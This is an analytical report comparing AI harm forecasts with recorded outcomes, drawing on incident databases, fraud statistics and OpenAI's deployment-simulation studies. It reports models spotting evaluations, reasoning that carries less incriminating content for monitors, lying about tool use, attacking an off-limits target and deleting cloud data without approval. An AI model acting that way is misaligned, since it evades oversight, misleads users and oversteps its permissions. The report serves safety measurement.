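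A study of generative AI comes closer to testing coverage, although this was not its purpose. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC repository. They started with a list of harms that combined two published taxonomies, and revised it as they read the incidents. Two researchers coded each report and settled disagreements by discussion. Only one of the 41 kinds of harm on the final list was new to the literature they had reviewed. They named it "overburdening ecosystems" and gave the example of magazines that closed their online submission portals because they received so many poor AI-written submissions.

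So researchers, taken together, had already described nearly every kind of harm in these reports. This is good evidence that the field's coverage is high, though one of the two taxonomies had been tested on incident reports and so had some benefit of hindsight. It is much weaker evidence that the people who released the systems foresaw the harms. Li and colleagues coded only six of the 499 incidents as cases in which a developer failed to anticipate a plausible use, but they were working from public reports, which seldom show what a developer had anticipated.

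Model cards suggest that coverage is low for individual developers, although it is high for the field as a whole. About 98% of the cards contain no substantive risk section, so if one of those models later harmed somebody, its card would have covered none of that harm. Neither result describes a careful company that assesses its products in private.

### Other counts of the incidents

Several other groups have classified incidents, and their results show how much the mix of incidents has changed. Velázquez and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Li and colleagues, used language models to classify 639 incident reports about all types of AI. In most of those incidents, the person harmed was the user and the harm was unintentional.

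For generative AI, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents (40%), more than any other cause. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Malicious use was the leading cause of incidents involving images, audio and video, while false statements presented as fact were a common cause of those involving text. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly protect its users, and that protecting everyone else requires studying how people use it.

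Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorted incidents by how the harm came about. This is the CSET analysis that warned against judging harm by capability. Hoffmann distinguishes six mechanisms:

- Harm by design: the developer builds the system to do harm, as with apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.
- Misuse: a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's intentions.
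- Attacks: somebody interferes with the system, and its behaviour then causes harm.
- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased.
- Failures of human oversight: the people who should catch the system's errors do not.
- Integration harm: a system that works as intended does damage in the setting where an organisation puts it.

Oversight can fail, as it did when a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to sit an English test for them. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled thousands of visas based on the results.

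Scheduling software at Starbucks caused integration harm. It matched staff to expected customers, as the company wanted, but gave workers short notice of their shifts and made their weekly hours vary widely. The software had not malfunctioned, so the harm resembles those that participants in the *Farsight* study tended to overlook.

Hoffmann then applied the six mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents, allowing more than one per incident. AI failures were the most common, with 89 incidents. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but Hoffmann could not tell which, because outsiders generally can't identify the model behind an incident.

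The latest edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents. The largest category is malicious actors, followed by system safety and failures, and people caused about half of all incidents intentionally. The current page gives no percentages for the categories, but in the earlier edition these two made up 35% and 22% of incidents, and fraud, scams and manipulation accounted for 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors. The tracker's timeline shows that the share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that were not capable or robust enough declined.

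In these counts, deliberate harm now makes up a large part of the record, as do ordinary failures. Hoffmann found that most incidents were unintentional, whereas in the tracker about half of the harm is intentional. Some of the difference arises because Hoffmann counted harm as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. A sample of 200 also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

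Agreement among these counts is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. All of them rely at least partly on the AI Incident Database, so any bias in what enters the database would affect them all.

### How incidents enter the record

The database's editors acknowledge this bias. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence operations, with 25. But reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election had led Atherton to search local coverage for earlier cases that the foreign press had ignored. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo. Without them, that group would fall from second place to joint sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures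 of how often harm occurs.

An automated source, such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, could avoid this dependence on one editor's interests. Li and colleagues chose not to use it because no editor reviews its entries by hand, unlike those in the other two repositories, and because it defines an incident more broadly.

Journalists also choose what to cover. Hoffmann notes that the database over-represents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate, and suspects that it contains too much misuse and too little integration harm. Li and colleagues add that companies have little reason to publish problems they find in their own tests, and that workers and students may hide their use of AI. If these suspicions are right, malicious use makes up less of total harm than of recorded incidents, and the developers' 4% is somewhat closer to the true share than it appears.

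The model cards and the incidents also mostly concern different systems. Atherton's list includes incidents involving robotaxis and delivery robots, and many involving ChatGPT. The companies responsible may have foreseen these events in internal documents, which Rao and colleagues did not have. The two groups overlap in places. Li and colleagues found that where they could identify the tool behind a fake sexual image, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. A proper test of coverage would pair each incident with the assessment made when the system involved was released, but Hoffmann's 48 ambiguous cases show that outsiders could not do this for a substantial part of the record.

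Incident databases largely miss slow harms. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, and the AI Incident Database defines it as a single event. Hoffmann lists harms that rarely take this form, including the energy AI uses, overreliance on it in education, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. In an earlier edition of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. People who come to depend on a chatbot tend to appear in the records only when something dramatic happens. Atherton's group of 11 chatbot incidents includes suicides and a killing, but no case in which the only harm was that someone stopped seeing friends.

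Statistical studies sometimes reveal harms that incident records miss. In 2016, Chicago's police adopted a system that detects gunfire from its sound. A 2024 evaluation, which Hoffmann describes, found that dispatches had roughly doubled and that officers were slower to reach emergency callers. Viewed individually, these late arrivals would not have looked like AI incidents.

Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm as "forward-looking", because such harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace and attract less news coverage. This is plausible, and it would be a mistake to cut those risks from a list because they make up only 4% of incidents. But the same defence could be made for any risk that rarely appears in the news, including one that never materialises. Incident records can't settle the matter, so someone would have to look at evidence such as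 employment figures or electricity use and work out how much of the change was due to AI.

### Weighting harm by its size

All the shares so far count each incident once, whatever its size. In Atherton's list, a system skipping graduates' names at a college ceremony is one incident, and so is the reported failure of Google's earthquake alert system to send urgent warnings to millions of people in 2023. A $13,000 extortion with a cloned voice counts the same as a platform reportedly used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

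Small incidents may also be common. An early set of severity ratings in the AI Incident Database covers 99 incidents. Annotators rated 46 of them negligible, meaning a minor inconvenience that was easy to fix, and only six severe. Another 16 were unclear.

The tracker also rates severity, using a language model to score each incident separately for several types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). Adding these scores into a total would be meaningless, because Mylius does not claim that a given score means the same amount of harm in different types. Spot checks also suggested that about a fifth of incidents might have a severity score one or two points away from what a human would give. The scores do support the MIT AI Risk Initiative's narrower finding, in an earlier edition, that malicious actors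 accounted for a growing share of incidents that did moderate or severe harm of several types at once.

Official figures can also help estimate the scale of a few kinds of harm. For fraud, the best source is the FBI's annual report on internet crime, and the report for 2025 is the first to count complaints that refer to AI separately. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of more than $893 million. They made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice that of the other complaints. Most of the losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

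The true amount could be higher or lower. Shadow AI Watch, a small website, quotes the FBI as saying that the FBI identifies these complaints from victims' statements and keywords, and that the number could be higher. Many victims would not know that a voice or photograph was fake. But a keyword search could also count scams that only advertise AI, such as those promising returns from an AI trading program that does not exist. Some victims would also have lost their money to an ordinary scam if AI had not been available.

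In a single year, the FBI alone received over 22,000 complaints linked to AI, about 26 times the 869 incidents that Rao and colleagues classified. Even if only a tenth of them really involved AI, they would outnumber those incidents by more than two to one. Malicious use ranks third in the table, behind discrimination and system failures, but adding the FBI's complaints would put it first by a wide margin.

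This makes the developers' emphasis look worse. If malicious use accounted for half of all harm by size, and the other six categories kept their proportions, the developers' overlap would drop from 70% to 50%. Developers foresaw fraud but gave it little attention, so they failed more in emphasis than in coverage.

Incident counts can also hide the scale of harm, because one incident may cover a single picture or hundreds of albums. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that assesses child sexual abuse imagery and works to remove it, reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Atherton's three-month batch has 12 incidents for all synthetic sexual abuse, including images of adults.

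A broad category can also hide changes within it, as the IWF figures show. The IWF announced in March 2026 that the total had risen by 14% from 2024, and it reports that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If these figures count the same material, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. An assessor in 2024 could have named the right kind of harm, predicted its total quite well, and still prepared for the wrong medium. The IWF cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. AI-made videos were also only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, assuming that total includes them.

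These figures do not fully rank the harms by size, because combining dollars and images requires a judgement about how much each matters. They also overrepresent harms that an official body already counts. Fraud victims can complain to the FBI, but no comparable office adds up the losses of people whom a biased or faulty system turned down for a job, a loan or a visa. In the voice recognition case, thousands of people lost their visas because of a single failure. If there were a complaints office for such decisions, the recorded harm from discrimination and system failures could also rise sharply, and might overtake fraud.

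## Predicting how often known failures occur after release

Incident records can't show how often an AI system fails, because they leave out the uses in which nothing went wrong. A developer that stores its users' conversations can count both the failures and the uses without one, so it can forecast a failure rate before release and check the forecast afterwards. OpenAI has tried this with several models, and the results are some of the most direct evidence on how accurately harm assessments predict what happens after release.

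### Why test scores are not rates

Developers often choose test prompts because they are hard. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target, which the model was not supposed to attack, in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, was tested without the public version's safeguards and attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did. The results are useful for comparing the two models, but they can't be used to work out how often GPT-5.6 Sol would attack off-limits targets in ordinary use.

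OpenAI's everyday safety tests have the same limitation. They use real conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the tests' error rates do not represent average use. Test sets also cover only failures for which somebody has written or collected prompts.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts to a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to identify most of the tests by obvious features such as exam-style questions.

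A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. If a model behaves better whenever it notices a test, it will fail more often in use than in the test. In tests for scheming (roughly, secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 26.8% of runs. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and never in four tests of ability, so this problem affects some tests much more than others.

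### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's alternative is deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. It has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after a message from the user and discard the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
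3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and freeze the measures. Each measure is a fixed set of instructions that another model uses to grade replies, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same measures to real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list lacked any important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

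For example, if the grader flags 12 of 100,000 new replies as harassment, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. Unlike a claim of "very low alignment risk", this forecast can be checked against the rate measured after release.

The replayed conversations also seemed realistic. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. But the method simulates only one reply. A real user would respond to that reply, and the conversation might then diverge from the original. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

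### How the forecasts scored

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast how often 20 kinds of failure would occur. Eleven involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or self-harm, and nine involved behaviour such as lying about completed work.

In 13 comparisons where the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times, and OpenAI's older tests, built from hard prompts, did so 7 times. Three of the older tests' six misses involved extremist content. Those tests had found no extremist replies from any of the models, so they could not predict a direction, although the real rate once rose about eighteenfold. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of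 27 cases and the older tests in 16. Nine of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and OpenAI made its forecasts for those models after they were already in use.

The predicted rates were close to the real ones on average. Across 60 combinations of model and failure, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This scale compares ratios, so predicting 1 instead of 2 is as large an error as predicting 100 instead of 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

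These figures are less impressive than they look, because common failures tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a naive forecast that each failure would be as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The two methods differ much more on individual failures, as six of the 20 show:

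| Failures per 100,000 replies | Simulation's forecast | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the naive forecast. It beat the forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but had no overall advantage (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as evidence for the simulation). Their scoring rule gave common failures the most weight. A large gain on lying about tools and a large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

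They point out that the simulation beat the naive forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this comparison favours the simulation, because the naive forecast assumes no change and so must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 of those categories. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change that much.

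The team filed its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, before any team member had looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set. In the first set, made before the release, the simulation had no significant advantage over either the naive forecast (p = 0.64) or the older tests (p = 0.13).

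After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in its inputs, though both corrections strengthened the methods it was trying to beat. In the final analysis, the team's method beat the older tests in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat this as confirmation.

### The calculator failure

The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The naive forecast would have been too low by a factor of only three.

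To find the source of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from the simulation software. The team then compared this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of the change in users' messages. Most of the largest errors came from the software. With perfectly realistic software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was sampling replies through a different system from the one that serves the public, and says it has since fixed this.

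This result is encouraging, but it comes from two similar chatbots released a few months apart. People may use a model with new abilities for different things, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would work for such a model. For the median category, the failure rate also varied more from week to week with the same model than it changed from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

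### Failures missing from the list

The only evidence that the audit in the third step can find something new also comes from calculator hacking, which is a single, fairly common failure. The team found the behaviour when it audited a simulation of GPT-5.1 after the fact, so OpenAI could have learned of it from such an audit before release.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of real conversations after release found none. The threshold assumes that the audit always notices a kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of replies would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies on average, and fewer than ten times in only about 0.5% of samples. If there were at most ten new kinds, the chance of missing any of them would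 be at most 5%.

The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten examples. Its one success, with calculator hacking, can't establish that. The audit also looked only for misaligned behaviour in the model's replies, a much narrower category than all the harms missing from the assessment.

### From flagged replies to harm

Emotional reliance, listed in the table, is close to the harm that the invented chatbot company missed. Here the developer had it on the list, and replies that encouraged it were three times as common as forecast. But the grader only counted replies, and nobody checked whether the people who received them came to depend on ChatGPT or saw less of their friends. A higher rate also doesn't necessarily mean much more harm. Calculator hacking can produce a correct sum, so its rate could rise twentyfold without much harm to anyone.

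The rates depend on the grader even when they are used only to count behaviour. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release, so if it missed half of all cases both times, a forecast could look perfect even though both figures were half the true rate. For some failures, the grader uses the model's written reasoning to judge whether a statement was knowingly false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Measured deception could therefore fall even if actual deception did not.

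The sample also excludes much of the use of OpenAI's models. It leaves out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies build products, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample would therefore not include a hospital that connected a model to its appointment system through the API, or a fraudster who used the API to write thousands of messages.

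Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and send requests to other computers. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, it could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict, so a separate experiment used a second model to imitate those systems' responses. The experiment covered about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and the second model had access to the original task, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier responses. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

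OpenAI later used this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that the model would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI reports increases of similar size when its staff used the model. This is a useful success, though OpenAI cautions that staff use differs from public use.

All of these results come from OpenAI and concern its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the main study without the company's private logs. OpenAI also could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much by the time it released GPT-5.6. It promised to make such checks a priority. A developer that keeps improving its method can avoid this problem by running the old measures alongside the new ones for one more release.

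### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had newer models answer 100,000 of these chats and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private data. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would fail less often were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

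Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. They marked six of their 19 categories as closest to the work of agents, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, a few very large errors probably account for much of that difference.

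The weakness makes sense, because about two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and few resembled the long tasks that people now give to agents. Yet WildChat brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though no model in the original chats had done this.

Auditors outside a company usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but predictions of concealed uncertainty got much worse. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, but they had no private data from three of the four companies to check the resulting rates against.

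### When a sample contains no failures

A simulation may contain no examples of a particular failure, but that doesn't mean the failure never happens. Suppose its true rate is p and the replies are independent of each other. The chance that n replies contain no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

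For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 100,000 replies contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003%, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion replies. Language models now receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

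The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that future use will resemble the sample. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and a billion replies could contain 60,000 failures.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day fails once a day on average. The probability of at least one failure on a given day is only 63%, because some days would have two or more and others none, but Angell and colleagues use a formula that treats the average as this probability. With ten million queries a day, at least one failure would be almost certain.

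A change in a small rate can also affect many replies. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with GPT-5.6 Sol, and judged that this did not materially change the model's overall risk. In a billion replies, that would mean 200,000 more with such content, although the rates count the model's output before later filters, which might stop some of it. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on how bad each reply is, which the rate doesn't measure.

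OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. Lowering the upper bound on a failure's rate to one in ten million would take 30 million replies without a failure, more than 20 times the number of conversations analysed in the whole study. Even that bound would be too high for a failure that could kill many people, so OpenAI presents simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing and targeted analysis of rare dangers.

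### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers may be able to forecast a rare failure without ever seeing it. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. Angell and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

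Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen with many more requests. For each request, they estimate an elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

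This means that the exponent of the highest probability that any request works shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will work about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen only refusals.

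Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. That is an improvement, since an underestimate gives a developer false confidence, but a factor of ten either way is still a wide margin for a decision about release.

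The method assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that people do not adapt their requests to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues say real attackers may well adapt. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a larger forecast would have cost too much. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the method to extend that far, but the straight-line trend it relies on may not continue.

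To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in most of their experiments, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. Then they sample from the unsafe version and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's rate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer.

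This method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it only on open models. The results also depended heavily on wording. Phi-4, another open model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question was reworded without changing its meaning. A developer who tested only the first version would have badly underestimated the risk.

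Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to accurately predict the worst results on requests they had held back. But the full set of requests consisted of 25 rewordings each of 309 questions. They split these requests at random, using 30% to make the predictions and 70% to check them, so almost every held-back request was a rewording of a question that had helped to make the forecast. The test therefore provides little evidence about questions on subjects that the developer never thought to include.

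## Four forecasts of AI harm compared with what happened

OpenAI's failure rates are unusual because most forecasts of AI harm contain no numbers. Forecasts in words are harder to score, but their original wording can still be compared with what happened. This section compares four well-documented cases: early text generators, deepfakes in elections, emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and AI agents that attacked outside organisations during tests.

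### Misuse of early text generators

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI added that there could be others it could not yet anticipate, and warned that such tools were making disinformation campaigns cheaper.

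OpenAI then released four versions of GPT-2, in increasing size, over nine months and studied the risks between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the studies by OpenAI and its partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. OpenAI also watched forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but little sign that anyone was acting on it.

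People rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But these scores measure only whether readers believe a text, not whether anyone will bother to produce it or how much harm believing it will do. Watching the forums was a more direct test, though Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

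They also expected somebody to build an easy public interface for producing text in bulk, because GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages. They called this a substantial threat but could not say when it would arrive. The prediction came true within a year, when OpenAI began opening its own interface to developers and researchers in June 2020, with a more capable model, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, had added fraudulent student essays and abuse of legal and governmental processes to the list of possible misuses.

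OpenAI had feared disinformation most among the possible misuses of GPT-3. After two years of real use, it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these purposes, and had not expected others to be so common. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

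Whether the 2019 list covered these examples depends on how one reads it. The list included spam, so OpenAI had foreseen misuse like the medical promotions, though apparently not how much of it there would be. It is less clear whether the list covered role-play, because it included abusive social media posts, but someone who acts out a racist fantasy with a chatbot may never post anything.

The emphasis on disinformation also led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content seem popular, might be the greater danger.

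The 2022 account has no breakdown by type, and it includes only the misuse that OpenAI detected. OpenAI had designed its detection mainly around risks such as political content and malware, so the amount of other misuse it found is fairly good evidence that other misuse was common. The account is weaker evidence that disinformation was rare, because skilled state groups are harder to catch. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of a discussion about GPT-3, had left open whether profit-driven spam or state disinformation deserved more worry.

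By 2026 the evidence that AI was helping fraudsters was much stronger. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) breaks down AI-related complaints by type of crime. Phishing, which OpenAI warned about in 2019, accounts for 803 complaints and about $10 million, or 1% of the losses. Investment scams caused most of the losses but make up only about a fifth of the complaints. The FBI says scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and to make videos in which celebrities appear to endorse an investment. OpenAI's warning that people could use GPT-2 to "impersonate others online" covers much of this, but GPT-2 could only produce text, so the losses from fake videos fall outside that forecast.

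Criminals also use language models for office work. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and write status reports that estimated how much money each victim would pay. The 2019 list included deceptive messages but not the management of a fraud business. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the messages may also be more engaging and less obviously foreign than those in traditional scams.

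People also use the same models to protect against scams. OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that its models helped to detect scams three times as often as they helped to create them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That ratio is a poor measure of net harm, since one scammer can use a single script on hundreds of people.

Influence operations were slower to have much effect. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (least impact) to 6 (most). None of the five operations it exposed in May 2024 scored above 2 (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024). In August 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian campaign at the lower end of category 3 that was built around a fake Israeli think tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, OpenAI sampled 36 of the site's articles and found that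 the operators had copied 34 of them from real academics. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported its first category 5 influence operation. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America that had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Its operators used ChatGPT to write internal and public material, but they also relied on local employees who interviewed experts and seemed to believe they worked for a genuine research centre. It isn't clear how much less the campaign would have achieved without AI.

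The conclusion that OpenAI had worried too much about disinformation looks less secure now than in 2022, when an auditor could reasonably have reached it. The 2019 forecast also included fraud, but none of the tests examined whether people could use GPT-2 to take money from anyone. The researchers did test propaganda, but they measured only proxies for harm.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years. It warned that AI was amplifying false information that could "destabilize societies". The forum based this forecast on a survey of expert opinion, not on a test.

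The US Department of Homeland Security made a narrower prediction. Straight Arrow's *OpenAI*, a news story from before the US election, reports that the department expected countries including Russia, Iran and China to try to use AI to influence the vote. This forecast was only about attempts, so it could be right even if every attempt failed.

In an early incident that seemed to confirm the fears, New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact, the magician who made the recording said it cost him $1 and took 20 minutes. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

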